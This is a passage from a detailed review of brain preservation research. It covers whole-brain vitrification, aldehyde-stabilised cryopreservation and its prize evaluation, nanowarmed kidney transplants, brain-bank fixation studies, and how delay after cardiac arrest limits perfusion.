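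Long-term potentiation in the dentate gyrus was almost identical to that in control slices, at 125% in both. Short-term plasticity, the brief change in a synapse's response during a rapid series of pulses, was much weaker than normal. Only about one run in three produced usable tissue. The team excluded the other brains from the analysis because the solution had not spread well enough or the tissue showed no electrical activity. German and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may therefore describe the best cases. Failed runs would be a more serious problem for a patient than in mouse experiments, because the procedure could not be repeated on another brain.

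The rewarmed brain never worked as a whole, with blood flowing through it and its regions signalling to each other. The researchers recorded from slices in a dish, which deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours even without vitrification, so slow damage could have gone undetected. They also concentrated on the dentate gyrus, whose cells had fared better in the earlier slice experiments. They did not test whether the tissue had kept anything the mouse had learned.

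The experiment nonetheless partly settles whether synapses depend on constant chemical repair, a question that heart surgery leaves open. The chemistry had stopped in the vitrified mouse tissue, for days in some cases, and the synapses worked again after rewarming. The rate of excitatory signals relative to inhibitory ones was also unchanged after whole-brain vitrification, which German and colleagues take as a sign that the pattern of synaptic strengths was probably not badly distorted.

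The group claims little about cryonics. Its mice had not experienced a long illness or the changes that occur around the time of death, and the group cautions against applying the results directly to large organs.

### Rabbit brains and Stephen Coles's brain

Gregory Fahy, the chief scientific officer of 21st Century Medicine and a former president of the Society for Cryobiology, has approached the problem by studying brain structure. In January 2026, he and his colleagues published images of rabbit and human brain tissue vitrified with M22. Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification* reproduces their abstract.

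The researchers pumped M22 through rabbit brains for an hour, then vitrified and rewarmed them. They added a fixative only after rewarming, to prepare the tissue for the microscope. They saw no damage from ice, and the structure looked preserved overall. But the brains had shrunk so much that the detail was distorted and hard to make out.

To see the structures that shrinkage had obscured, the team washed some of the M22 out of other rabbit brains before fixing them. Full-strength M22 contains a little over 9 moles of cryoprotectant per litre. As the concentration fell from 5 to 3 moles per litre, the brain expanded and well-defined features reappeared, most clearly at 3. At 1 mole per litre, there was new damage, and some neurons looked as if they had burst. Fahy and his colleagues attribute this damage to incomplete removal of the M22, which left the cells drawing in water. They consider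 it preventable and report having since washed out all of the M22 without it, but they have not yet published those images.

The human tissue came from Stephen Coles, a friend of Fahy's who died of cancer in December 2014 at the age of 73. According to *Dr. Gregory Fahy on major evidence for human cryopreservation*, Coles had given researchers permission to sample his brain and test how well the samples were preserved. Conditions were far from ideal because his brain had been short of oxygen for about two days before legal death, and three more hours passed, with the body cooled, before perfusion began.

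The team pumped M22 through the whole brain, then took small pieces from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and kept them in liquid nitrogen for four years. No ice formed in them during cooling or warming. Under the electron microscope, the cells and synapses were dehydrated and dark but mostly intact. When the researchers diluted the M22 in some pieces, the pyramidal cells, which are neurons with triangular bodies, returned to their normal shape.

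These samples show that M22 can reach at least part of a human cortex hours after death, in a high enough concentration to prevent ice. This does not establish that a whole human brain would vitrify, because the team cooled only small pieces, which lose heat far faster than an intact brain. Pieces of cortex also give no information about regions deeper in the brain.

The main objection is that nobody has shown that the connections can be traced. McKenzie and colleagues described the tissue in earlier images of M22-treated rabbit brains as shrunken and difficult to interpret. The new images are better, especially at 3 moles per litre, but in places it is still hard to tell whether a shape is one nerve fibre or two pressed together. A torn membrane could also go unnoticed in tissue this compact. The problem is greater for the human samples because the team examined the re-expanded pieces only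 with a light microscope, which is enough to recognise a cell's shape but not to follow its finest fibres or judge whether its synapses are intact.

Fahy and his colleagues conclude that vitrification can preserve most of the brain's fine structure without fixation, and they call their work the first direct evidence that human cryopreservation is feasible. The interviewer, who worked with Fahy on the Coles case, calls the results excellent. The Alcor Podcast's *Landmark Brain Preservation Research* describes the results more cautiously, as some of the first direct evidence that vitrification preserves mammalian brain structure.

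The best support for their view is the re-expansion. Adding water brought back neurons with normal outlines and recognisable synapses, which would be unlikely if shrinkage had reduced the tissue to fragments. No one had shown this much before for a brain vitrified this way. But a brain could recover this well and still have lost many of its thinnest fibres. To find out, researchers could fully re-expand a vitrified brain and try to trace the fibres in randomly chosen places.

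Scientists at ATP-Bio, a research centre led by the University of Minnesota, work on preserving organs for transplant. In *From Brain Preservation to Organ Banking*, they respond to the news coverage of Coles's brain by arguing that the most immediate benefit of cryopreservation will be storing organs and tissues for patients who need them.

### The problem of size

Both groups' results came from small animals or small pieces of tissue, and larger things cool more slowly. When heat can escape only through the surface, the time needed to cool the centre grows with the square of the thickness, so doubling the thickness makes cooling take four times as long.

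If a mouse brain is 5 mm thick and a human brain is 130 mm, the human brain is 26 times as thick. Cooling or warming time grows with the square of thickness, so the human brain takes about 680 times as long by the same method. It takes about 138,000 times as long as one of German's 0.35 mm slices.

In the whole-brain experiments, the mouse brains cooled at an average of at least 2.45°C per second. At that rate, cooling from −10°C to −140°C takes a little under a minute. Multiplying that time by 676 gives about ten hours. Warming would be nearly as slow, at roughly 0.4°C per minute instead of 4°C per second. These figures are rough because a brain is not a flat slab and the details depend on the equipment, but no plausible correction would reduce hours to seconds.

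A colder bath does not help much, because it increases the temperature difference between the surface and the centre, and that difference cracks the glass. A solution that turns to glass at a higher temperature would reduce the stress, but the solutions in common use have fairly similar ingredients, and researchers have seldom studied the temperature at which they turn to glass.

A larger brain cools and warms more slowly, which gives ice more time to form, so it needs a more concentrated and therefore more toxic solution. Kidney researchers face the same problem. *Kidney tissue loading reduces the critical cooling and warming rates* (2024) suggests using more concentrated solutions, from the same family as M22, for human-sized organs. But *Toxicity Measurements for Human-Scale Organ Vitrification CPAs* compared three solutions on rat kidney slices and found M22 the most toxic and VM3 the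 least. V3, which German's group used to get working synapses, is a variant of VM3.

The best evidence of restored function comes from V3, while the best evidence from a human brain comes from M22. Nobody has restored synaptic function in a brain treated with M22 or shown that V3 could keep ice out of something as large as a human brain.

Loading the cryoprotectant is less affected by size. Capillaries run close to nearly every cell in a human brain, as they do in a mouse's, so the chemicals travel about the same distance once they reach the smallest vessels. Vessels that clot or swell shut after death can keep the chemicals from getting that far. Cold solution pumped through the vessels can also cool the brain, but only until the liquid becomes too thick to pump. After that, the heat normally has to leave through the brain's surface.

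### Kidneys that worked after rewarming

Organ researchers have made more progress with larger tissues, mainly by finding a better way to warm them. Their first success was a rabbit kidney, which Fahy's group described in 2009. The researchers loaded it with M22, cooled it to −135°C, rewarmed it and transplanted it into a rabbit that had no other kidney. *Scientific Justification of Cryonics Practice* emphasises that the kidney worked well enough to keep the animal alive, while Scientific American adds that it had been vitrified for only about ten minutes and performed poorly. According to *Preserved Kidneys Rewarmed and Transplanted in Rats*, nobody has reproduced that transplant.

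Warming was a large part of the difficulty. In *Vitrification and Nanowarming of Kidneys*, Sharma, Rao and colleagues (2021) put the limit for warming from the outside at about 3 millilitres, and a human brain is several hundred times that size. Larger volumes warm too slowly or too unevenly, so they form ice or crack.

Their remedy, nanowarming, heats the organ from within. Before cooling, researchers add tiny particles of iron oxide to the solution and pump it into the organ's blood vessels. To rewarm the organ, they place it inside a coil that produces a rapidly alternating magnetic field. The field heats the particles, which warm the tissue around them. Because the particles are spread through the vessels, the centre of the organ warms at about the same time as the surface, so in principle the method works for organs of any size. Other researchers have warmed vitrified kidneys without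 particles, using radio-frequency fields that heat the tissue directly.

In 2023 a team at the University of Minnesota used nanowarming on rat kidneys stored for up to 100 days. The team had switched to a solution less toxic to kidneys after an earlier one caused too much damage. The rats that received the rewarmed kidneys had no other kidney and survived the full 30 days of the experiment. The researchers described their method as the first repeatable one for preserving whole organs this way.

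Freethink's *Cryogenically frozen organs successfully transplanted into rats for the first time* reports that the team saw no physical reason for the method to fail in larger organs and thought tests on human organs might be only a year or two away. Those tests have taken longer, and the team was still planning its tests on human kidneys in October 2026.

In 2025, researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital cryopreserved a pig kidney for ten days, then transplanted it into a living pig, where it worked, according to the University of Minnesota's *NSF-funded researchers successfully transplant cryopreserved pig kidney*. In October 2026, a University of Minnesota team announced that it had vitrified pig kidneys, stored them at −150°C for months, and in one case for more than a year, and then rewarmed and transplanted them. A pig kidney weighs about 100 grams, according to Phelan (2026) in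 *Scientists Just Revived Pig Kidneys Frozen for a Year*, and is close to a human one in size and shape. Gardner (2026), announcing the result for ATP-Bio in *Landmark Study Demonstrates First Successful Long-Term Cryopreservation and Nanowarming of Human-Scale Kidneys*, described it as the first of its kind at human scale.

The transplanted kidneys regained their colour and produced urine, but only about two-thirds of the normal amount. They also showed signs of injury, which the team attributes to the cryoprotectant. *MIT Technology Review Reports Pig Kidneys Frozen for Months Rewarmed and Functioning* (2026) quotes outside researchers who call the work a milestone. It also quotes Fahy, who cautions that the experiments cannot show whether the kidneys would have kept an animal alive. The 2023 rat result is still stronger on that point.

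The kidney work supports the case for brains less directly than *Scientific Justification of Cryonics Practice* argues. The paper reasons that a brain makes consciousness as a kidney makes urine, so if preserving structure and restoring physiology is enough for a kidney, it should be enough for a brain. As a claim about physical causes this seems reasonable, and German's results fit it. But a kidney tolerates damage much better. Its very large number of filtering units all do the same job, and it can lose a third of its output and still be well worth transplanting. A brain that lost a third of its connections might still produce consciousness but have lost much of what the person knew. Kidneys also have no blood–brain barrier, so the transplant researchers never had to solve the problem that made the mouse brains shrink.

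Nanowarming also solves the part of the problem that matters least to a cryonics team today, because nobody needs to rewarm a patient yet. A revival method that repaired or scanned the brain while it was still cold might never require rewarming. Patients do have to be cooled now, and the particles can only add heat. The Minnesota team makes a similar point about human-scale organs. Phelan reports that, in the team's view, warming is no longer the main difficulty, and the harder problems are cooling the organ, keeping the solution stable, getting it into the tissue and limiting its toxicity. German and colleagues expect that larger systems may need ways to cool the whole volume at once, as well as to warm it.

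## Fixing the brain with aldehydes before cooling

Teams that try to keep a brain's cells alive while vitrifying it have to balance the risk of shrinking the brain against the risk of poisoning its cells. Fixing the brain with an aldehyde first leaves no metabolism to poison, so the cryoprotectant can be loaded over hours. Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of molecular nanotechnology, discussed this combination in *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *21st Century Medicine’s Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation*, nobody seriously tested it on a whole mammalian brain until 2015.

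### What an aldehyde does to a cell

A glutaraldehyde molecule has a reactive group at each end that can bond to a protein, so one molecule can link two proteins. Many of these cross-links turn the contents of a cell into a mesh anchored to the cell's internal scaffolding.

Dead tissue decays largely because its own enzymes stay active. Enzymes are proteins, so aldehydes cross-link them too, and a cross-linked enzyme can't function normally. The Brain Preservation Foundation reports that almost all normal decay stops within a few minutes of starting the fixative, and that after an hour the brain can sit at room temperature for days without significant change.

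Fixed cells should also hold their shape better in a concentrated solution. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues added glutaraldehyde to their cryoprotectant for this reason (*Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, 2026). It was one of several changes they made after an earlier version of their method damaged the samples.

### The procedure published in 2015

Robert McIntyre (now Aurelia Song) and Gregory Fahy developed aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation (ASC) at 21st Century Medicine and published the method in the journal *Cryobiology* in 2015.

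The procedure starts while the animal is unconscious but still alive. The team connects a pump to its arteries, washes out the blood and sends in a fixative containing 3% glutaraldehyde. Over several hours, the team gradually adds a cryoprotectant, ethylene glycol, to the fixative until it reaches a concentration of 65% (Hayworth 2018, *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self*). The brain then goes into a freezer at −135°C, where it solidifies into a glass.

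At that strength, the Erlangen group's mixture reduced the metabolism of living mouse brain slices by more than half. A fixed brain has no metabolism to preserve, so the team can use enough cryoprotectant to make slow cooling safe, which is important for an organ as large as a human brain.

The blood–brain barrier was still a problem after fixation. Song, in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, calls this the hardest part of about nine months of work. Even very long perfusion left the brain dehydrated, so the team had to use other chemicals to make the barrier leakier. This would be dangerous in a living brain, where the barrier keeps harmful substances in the blood away from neurons, but a fixed brain no longer needs that protection.

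The rabbit brains showed no obvious shrinkage, whereas the company's ordinary vitrification had shrunk brains to half their size. Song adapted the method to pigs in one day.

### The prize as a test

The best evidence for ASC comes from a competition. In 2010 the Brain Preservation Foundation offered $100,000, pledged by the entrepreneur Saar Wilf, for preserving a whole brain with every nerve fibre and synapse intact and traceable. Its *Rules for the Brain Preservation Technology Prize* (2010) also required a convincing case that the brain would last more than 100 years. Judges were to inspect surfaces at one-millimetre intervals through the brain, and at least three small blocks in three dimensions. A team had to succeed with two brains, the second under supervision, and publish its method. For the large-animal award, the surgery had to be suitable for a hospital and potentially cost less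 than $20,000.

Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who maps the wiring of brains, is president of the Brain Preservation Foundation. In September 2015 he spent three days at the company's laboratory in California. The foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images* records that he and Michael Shermer, an adviser to the foundation, watched the whole procedure on a rabbit. Hayworth saw the brain go into storage and come out solid the next day. According to Song, Hayworth put tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever he left them unwatched, then cut and imaged them himself at his institute.

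Hayworth used a beam of ions to shave the surface off each sample a few nanometres at a time, while an electron microscope photographed every new surface. The stacked photographs make a three-dimensional image. He scanned the prize entries at resolutions of 8 and 16 nanometres, and he and Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist at Princeton, followed neurons through the stacks.

The preserved rabbit brain won a $26,735 prize in February 2016. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Newly invented Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation procedure wins Brain Preservation Prize* describes a close race with Shawn Mikula of the Max Planck Society, who had embedded a mouse brain in plastic. Hayworth disqualified Mikula's entry after finding damage in the core of the mouse brain. The preserved pig brain won an $80,000 prize in 2018.

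This test was much stricter than peer review, but not fully independent. The foundation helped fund the experiments, and its president witnessed the procedure, took the images and was one of the two judges. He also favours developing ASC for patients. The main safeguard is that the foundation released the images and three-dimensional data, so anyone who doubts the verdict can try tracing the fibres.

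### What the samples cannot rule out

Nobody can image a whole pig brain at this resolution, so the award depended on samples. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* presents image stacks from four sites that Hayworth chose more or less at random. The stacks at the finest resolution cover about 22,000 cubic microns in total, less than a forty-thousandth of a cubic millimetre.

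Four good sites alone are weak evidence about the whole brain. If a fraction p of the brain were untraceable, the chance that four random sites would all look good would be (1 − p)⁴. That chance is still one in 16 when half the brain is untraceable, and it drops below one in 20 only when p exceeds 53%.

Hayworth also scanned several other regions of the pig brain, with similar results. He looked for ice damage as the team cut the brain into blocks and thin slices, and saw none. For the rabbit, he examined hundreds of regions in ordinary electron micrographs. If 200 random sites all look good, the same calculation lowers the limit from 53% to about 1.5%. However, healthy-looking tissue in a flat image doesn't prove that a fibre can be followed, and the rabbit's three-dimensional stacks all came from one slice.

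A patch that the fixative never reached could still have gone unnoticed, and none of the image stacks is deep enough to trace a fibre from one region to another. The rabbit brain was also stored for only one night, so the claim that a brain could be stored for a century depends on the physics of glass rather than on the experiment.

The awards provide even less evidence about patients, because the animals were alive when the fixative went in. In *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain*, the Brain Preservation Foundation declined to support offering ASC to people, arguing that one laboratory demonstration cannot settle questions of quality control. Hayworth had already given his own answer, a "steadfast NO", when asked after the rabbit award whether cryonics organisations should start offering ASC at once, in the foundation's *The prize win is a vindication of the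 idea of cryonics*. Song has since adapted the method for use after the heart has stopped and reports traceable tissue from a pig.

### Fixation or vitrification alone

*Chemical Brain Preservation and Human Suspended Animation* (de Wolf, 2013), published in Alcor's magazine, sets out the usual case against fixation. Only reviving an animal and seeing whether it remembers would convince a sceptic, and researchers can never do this with a cross-linked brain. Defenders of fixation will therefore always face the objection that it has lost something essential. De Wolf adds that researchers can improve vitrification step by step towards true suspended animation, but cannot do the same with fixation.

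He also thought the prize favoured fixation, because the judges' technique suits fixed tissue and can miss synapses in a dehydrated brain. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *What is Brain Preservation?* describes some allowance for this: competitors using cold could have small samples embedded after thawing instead of the whole brain. His basic complaint is fair, but it only shows that the structure of a vitrified brain might be better than it looks, whereas judges could see the structure with ASC.

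De Wolf's argument about keeping options open seems stronger to me than his argument about the prize.

A future team could still fix or scan a brain that was vitrified without aldehydes, but nobody today can reverse aldehyde fixation. People who choose fixation will therefore miss out if doctors one day learn to revive vitrified brains by careful warming.

That loss matters less for someone preserved now, because present methods leave a vitrified human brain dehydrated and poisoned. Warming alone would not revive it, and it would need repair on a molecular scale. Technology capable of such repair might also be able to cut cross-links. The Brain Preservation Foundation's 2010 rules, which allowed chemically fixed brains, listed molecular repair as one route to revival. By 2018 the foundation was calling biological revival after fixation impossible and looking to emulation instead. Hayworth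 called ASC "cryonics for uploaders".

de Wolf doubts that the repair would be equally easy, and suggests that restoring a cross-linked brain might take more information and money than restoring one that was simply frozen. McKenzie and colleagues put the reversal of cross-links well beyond current technology. Nobody can settle this yet. But undoing a bond between two molecules that are still in place is a different problem from working out where a torn membrane belonged, and only the second involves lost information.

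The choice therefore depends partly on what kind of revival a person would accept. ASC will stay ahead on preserving structure until a brain vitrified without aldehydes passes the same tracing test. After that, according to *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a commentary on Fahy's rabbit work, the question would be which method works better in realistic conditions.

### Which molecules stay in place

Glutaraldehyde holds most proteins in place and leaves their amino acid sequences intact. The foundation's main evidence is that Collman and colleagues used antibodies to locate many kinds of protein in glutaraldehyde-fixed brain tissue. This suggests that receptors and ion channels would still be identifiable, although Hayworth concedes that antibody staining is often harder after this fixative. Song goes further, saying ASC retains virtually all proteins, nucleic acids and lipids.

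Of these, lipids, the fatty molecules that make up membranes, are held in place least firmly. Glutaraldehyde does not cross-link many of them, so they would drift out of position over months if the fixed brain were kept warm. Deep cooling prevents that. The pig brain still contained "myelin figures", abnormal clumps of lipid inside cells, which Hayworth judged too minor to affect tracing.

Fixation also changes the shape of the tissue. *Ultrastructural analysis of adult mouse neocortex comparing aldehyde perfusion with cryo fixation* (Korogod, Petersen and Knott, 2015) compared aldehyde-fixed mouse cortex with cortex frozen very rapidly under high pressure. The frozen tissue had more space between its cells and less volume taken up by glia, the brain's support cells. It also had more vesicles, the packets of signalling chemical, docked at the synapses.

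These differences matter because de Wolf had complained that researchers could only judge fixed brains against images of other fixed brains. Korogod's team supplied a different standard, which showed that aldehydes did distort the tissue. If the distortion is regular, future analysts could correct for it, and McKenzie and colleagues cite algorithms that already recover the lost space between cells. The difference in vesicle count is more worrying because the count may affect how strongly a synapse signals.

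### Soaking the brain instead

Brain banks usually put the brain, or half of it, in formalin, a solution of formaldehyde, instead of pumping fixative through the blood vessels. This is cheap and doesn't require working blood vessels, but the fixative has to soak in from the surface. In one experiment, a day in formalin at room temperature fixed only the tissue within one or two centimetres of the brain's surface or its inner cavities. Banks refrigerate the brain to slow decay while the fixative soaks in.

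Garrood, Thorn and colleagues (2025), in *Preservation of cellular structure via immersion fixation in brain banking*, examined 40 human brains placed in formalin between 9 and 81 hours after death. Under a light microscope, only two of 321 areas appeared to contain many cells in late-stage decay, and the deeper regions looked no worse than the surface. The team also examined cortex from ten brains under an electron microscope and found recognisable synapses in all ten. In the few samples they imaged in depth, they could follow all 18 synapses and 25 axons they attempted.

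Those were easy targets because the axons had thick myelin coats and the team could already see the synapses clearly. The team did not try to trace the thin, bare fibres that make up much of the brain's wiring. The electron microscope samples also came only from near the surface, which formalin reaches first.

A second study, *Evaluating ultrastructural preservation quality in banked brain tissue* (Garrood, Keberle and colleagues, 2025), included deeper tissue and had less encouraging results. The researchers looked for pale areas between cells where membranes had become indistinct and thin fibres seemed to be missing. For each of nine people and one dog, they graded five images from the cortex and five from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. They had pumped formalin through every brain except the last in the table, which they only soaked.

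| Hours from death to fixation | Cortex images with the defect | Thalamus images with the defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (dog) | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2.5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 4.25 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 17 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 20 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 36 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 61 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 72 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 91 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 96 (soaked only) | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Every human brain had the defect somewhere. The team found no significant link between the defect and the delay, but ten brains are too few to rule one out, and nobody knew how long each body had been refrigerated. Incomplete perfusion may explain some of the damage, since most of the brains still had blood in their vessels. Formalin would then have reached the thalamus late, by soaking in from outside. The soaked brain did surprisingly well, but there was only one.

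Light microscopy of the same brains showed largely intact cells and continuous nerve fibres, even after 96 hours. Garrood and colleagues offer two explanations for the mismatch. The fine structure may be gone, or enough molecules may remain to mark its position but be too sparse for current stains to show. These images can't distinguish between the two explanations, and the difference is crucial for a preserved patient.

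After fixation, a provider can store the brain in fluid, as Sparks does, or add cryoprotectant and cool it. Fluid storage is simple and can keep the shapes of cells recognisable for decades, but antibodies gradually stop binding to some proteins, which suggests that the proteins' chemistry is changing. Garrood's 2026 study tested adding cryoprotectant without a pump, by soaking fixed brains in ethylene glycol and sugar before storing them at −20°C. CT scans of three human brains showed that the mixture took about nine months to spread throughout. In samples of dog brain, a hurried first attempt left ice damage in the white matter, while a slower version preserved the fine structure. The team has not yet examined a whole human brain under the microscope after the full process.

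## Preserving a dying patient: delay, blood flow and the law

The rabbit and the pig whose brains won the Brain Preservation Foundation's prizes were alive when the fixative reached them. The law doesn't allow that for people, so even in the best case a patient's brain goes without blood for several minutes. Although doctors sometimes resuscitate people after that long, the delay makes preservation harder, because the blood vessels that must carry the preservation chemicals start to block almost at once.

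### Why the vessels block

Ischaemia, the lack of blood flow, soon deprives brain cells of the energy that runs their ion pumps. Sodium and water enter the cells, which swell. Some of the water comes from the cerebrospinal fluid around the brain. *Mechanical perfusion in brain banking* (Garrood, Keberle and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which this fluid began entering the tissue two or three minutes after circulation stopped, and the inflow peaked at about seven minutes.

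Astrocytes swell early and squeeze the capillaries. Clots and stacks of red cells block the vessels, and cells in the vessel walls swell or contract. If a restarted heart or a pump then restores pressure, fluid flows through the large arteries but doesn't reach some of the tissue. Resuscitation researchers call this the no-reflow phenomenon.

No-reflow is patchy because a brain without oxygen can't adjust its vessels to keep the flow even, as a living brain does. The vessels that happen to clear first offer the least resistance, so they take most of the fluid and the blocked vessels nearby don't clear.

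Higher pressure helps fill more of the brain, up to a point. *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?* (Kalfus, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a rabbit experiment in which 22 mmHg was enough to fill 95% of the brain after five minutes without blood. Filling the whole brain took more than 50 mmHg after ten minutes and about 103 mmHg after thirty. But ischaemia makes vessels leaky, so high pressure can force fluid into the tissue. In 14 of 66 human heads, Garrood's team saw nervous tissue suddenly bulge out through the spinal canal, often just after an increase in flow.

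### Is there a cut-off?

Preservation researchers have proposed limits on the delay ranging from about 10 to 30 minutes. Kalfus and colleagues looked for such a limit in 60 studies, nearly all on animals, and found a steep decline but no consistent threshold.

Some of the steepest declines come from experiments that used carbon black, a suspension of fine particles that shows which vessels are open. In one rabbit study, the carbon filled the whole brain if blood flow had stopped for less than five minutes. After 15 minutes, about half the brain failed to fill, and after 30 minutes, about 60% failed to fill. In other experiments, animals whose own blood started flowing again had nearly complete coverage after 30 or even 60 minutes.

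The gap probably comes mostly from differences in method. Carbon particles can clog vessels even in animals without ischaemia, so the older figures may be too pessimistic. The figures for blood may be too optimistic, because researchers often measured flow region by region and could have missed blocked capillaries. They had also cooled or treated many of those animals, and a beating heart pushes blood for much longer than a single injection of carbon lasts.

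Kalfus and colleagues are confident that no team has replicated a protocol that reliably perfuses nearly all of the brain, in nearly all animals, after any set delay. They all work for preservation providers, which gives them a reason to play down a strict limit on the delay, though their employers disagree about how long the delay can be.

A team can extend the time available for preservation, but the most effective measures come before the heart stops. Giving rabbits mannitol before 15 minutes of ischaemia cut the unfilled part of the brain from 51% to 8%. Piglets cooled to 18°C beforehand had measurable blood flow in every brain region after an hour without circulation.

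Some blockage also clears once blood is flowing again. In rabbits, 44% of the brain failed to fill immediately after 15 minutes of ischaemia, but only 13% failed after a further 15 minutes of normal circulation. Chest compressions are a poor substitute for normal circulation, especially if they start late. When researchers began them on rabbits one minute after cardiac arrest, blood flow in the cortex reached 28% of normal. With a three-minute delay it reached 9%, and with a nine-minute delay the researchers detected none.

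### Cells outlast the vessels

Cell structure breaks down much more slowly than blood vessels become blocked. The clearest timings come from a rat study, *Ultrastructural Characterization of Prolonged Normothermic and Cold Cerebral Ischemia* (de Wolf, Phaedra and colleagues, 2020). The researchers stopped the animals' hearts, kept the bodies at either 37°C or 0°C, and later examined the cortex under an electron microscope.

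| Change in the rat's cortex | At 37°C | At 0°C |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking vessels, clumped DNA in the nucleus | 1 hour | 24 hours |
| Degraded synapses | 6 hours | 1 week |
| Advanced tissue death | 36 hours | 2 months |

Cooling to 0°C slowed these changes by a factor of roughly 24 to 40, but it doesn't unblock capillaries. A patient who cools quickly after death may keep recognisable cells for days and still be impossible to perfuse properly. The timings are rough because the researchers judged the images by eye. Even if a synapse is still recognisable at five hours, the fibres around it may already be impossible to trace.

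A 2019 experiment at Yale showed that some brain cells can resume functioning after death. The researchers pumped a blood substitute through isolated pig brains at normal body temperature, up to four hours after death. The fluid carried oxygen, could not clot and was meant to limit swelling. The brains used energy again, their blood vessels could widen, and their synapses showed some spontaneous activity.

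The Yale team saw no organised electrical activity across the pigs' brains, so it did not revive a mind. It also did not test whether any memory had survived. According to Medical Xpress' *Scientists restore some functions in a pig's brain hours after death* (2019), everyone involved had agreed in advance that experiments reviving such activity could not go ahead without clear ethical standards and oversight. The result is also consistent with early no-reflow. Garrood and colleagues mention that fluid first went into the pigs' carotid arteries after a wait of only ten minutes, which may be why the vessels were still usable hours later.

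The largest relevant human dataset is Garrood's own. The team pumped formalin into the brains of 77 body donors, on average about 37 hours after death, and graded how far it had spread. Five of the nine team members work for Sparks Brain Preservation. Longer delays were associated with worse surface grades (r = −0.45), but delay accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (r² ≈ 0.20). How a person died probably matters a good deal too, because a slow decline can inflame blood vessels and cause clots before the heart stops.

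A few brains still had moderate or good surface grades in some regions six to eight days after death. A clear surface can hide blocked capillaries, so these grades don't necessarily contradict a limit measured in minutes. In the 11 brains that the team examined under a microscope, the larger vessels had often emptied while the capillaries beside them were still full of blood. Surface grades for the whole brain also had no significant correlation with grades from CT scans. Pale, firm tissue therefore gives a provider some evidence that the chemicals reached the brain, but not that they reached every part of it.

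### Nectome's pigs

Aurelia Song founded the company Nectome and spent years trying to make aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation work after death. In March 2026 she, LaVergne and Borys Wróbel, Nectome's chief scientist, posted a preprint on the results in pigs. According to the abstract, reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, a team must begin washing out the blood within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest.

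The new protocol imitates a planned, assisted death. The team gives the animal a drug to hinder clotting before its heart stops. After the heart stops, they open the vessels and perfuse the brain much as in the original method. Song reports completing the surgery on one pig in four and a half minutes. Brains perfused in time looked well preserved under light and electron microscopes, and the researchers could trace nerve fibres in three-dimensional samples.

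The 14-minute limit rests on very few animals. Kalfus and colleagues, who include Wróbel, report that one pig was well preserved after 13.8 minutes without circulation, and two were not, after 18.3 and 22.8 minutes. The limit for those pigs presumably lay between 13.8 and 18.3 minutes, but pigs differ, and one success doesn't show that the method is reliable at 13.8 minutes. Even if it failed in half of all pigs at that delay, a single trial would have a 50% chance of success.

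Elsewhere Song gives a limit of twelve minutes, which comes from earlier experiments on rats and so doesn't contradict the pig result. The company uses this limit for its customers. In Song (2026), *Less Dead*, it applies to a quick death from respiratory failure. An elderly patient with narrowed arteries, or one whose circulation has been failing for a day, may have less time.

The evidence also has the usual sampling problem. The pig image in Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) comes from the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain. Kalfus's group found defects in the white matter of pig brains that it had perfused after death, especially in the border zones between the territories of major arteries. Faults in Nectome's brains would be most likely in those areas, and a few good samples from the cortex provide little evidence about them.

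### Who has checked the results

Song and her co-authors have a direct financial interest, because Nectome has been selling preservations in advance. Some outsiders have examined the work. Kenneth Hayworth, who judged the earlier prizes, is credited with the microscope image of the pig brain, but he has a connection to the company because Song has asked him to help with its certification.

*Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* describes a full demonstration on a rat, which Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, watched. Song waited five minutes after the rat's heart stopped, to allow for the time that surgery on a larger animal would take, and then perfused it for about nine hours. She stored half the brain at −32°C and, as a stress test, left the other half in an oven at 60°C overnight.

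Critch chose the slices with a random number generator and took them to a laboratory in Berkeley for imaging. After consulting several neuroscientists, he judged both halves traceable and recommended an investment of $550,000, which Nectome has received. Random selection was a good safeguard against showing only the best tissue. But the test covered only one rat after a five-minute delay, well short of the claimed limit. The sample images that Song published from it are flat. Nobody outside the company has repeated the pig experiment.

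### A human brain after 90 minutes

Song has also published an image from a human brain, and it is much worse. The donor was a 46-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He chose medical aid in dying and gave his body to research. Song began perfusing the body about 90 minutes after death.

Song calls it the best-preserved whole human brain she has seen. But some regions received no fluid, and in one that did, there was swelling around a capillary and the surrounding mesh of fine fibres was indistinct. Hayworth reviewed the images and did not think the tissue was traceable. Song reports the same of every other human brain she preserved after an appreciable delay. This evidence is more persuasive than most of what companies publish about themselves, because it ruled out the business she had first imagined. She had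 hoped for a two-hour window, which would have let her work with ordinary hospices.

The result is surprising because synapses in the rat timings took six hours to degrade at body temperature. Tracing a fibre is harder than recognising a synapse, so fibres could become untraceable well before synapses degrade. Pumping fluid through leaky vessels may also have caused some of the swelling. We can't tell from a single case which explanation is right, but if late pumping does the harm, cooling a delayed patient's brain and soaking it in fixative might preserve it better.

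### What this means for people already in storage

Song describes ordinary cryonics as an emergency service that often learns of a death afterwards and arrives hours or days late. She is a competitor, and her description is unfair to a well-run standby, in which a team at the bedside can start compressions and cooling within minutes of the pronouncement of death. If the team restores some circulation before the vessels block, the limit for a brain left without any blood flow doesn't strictly apply.

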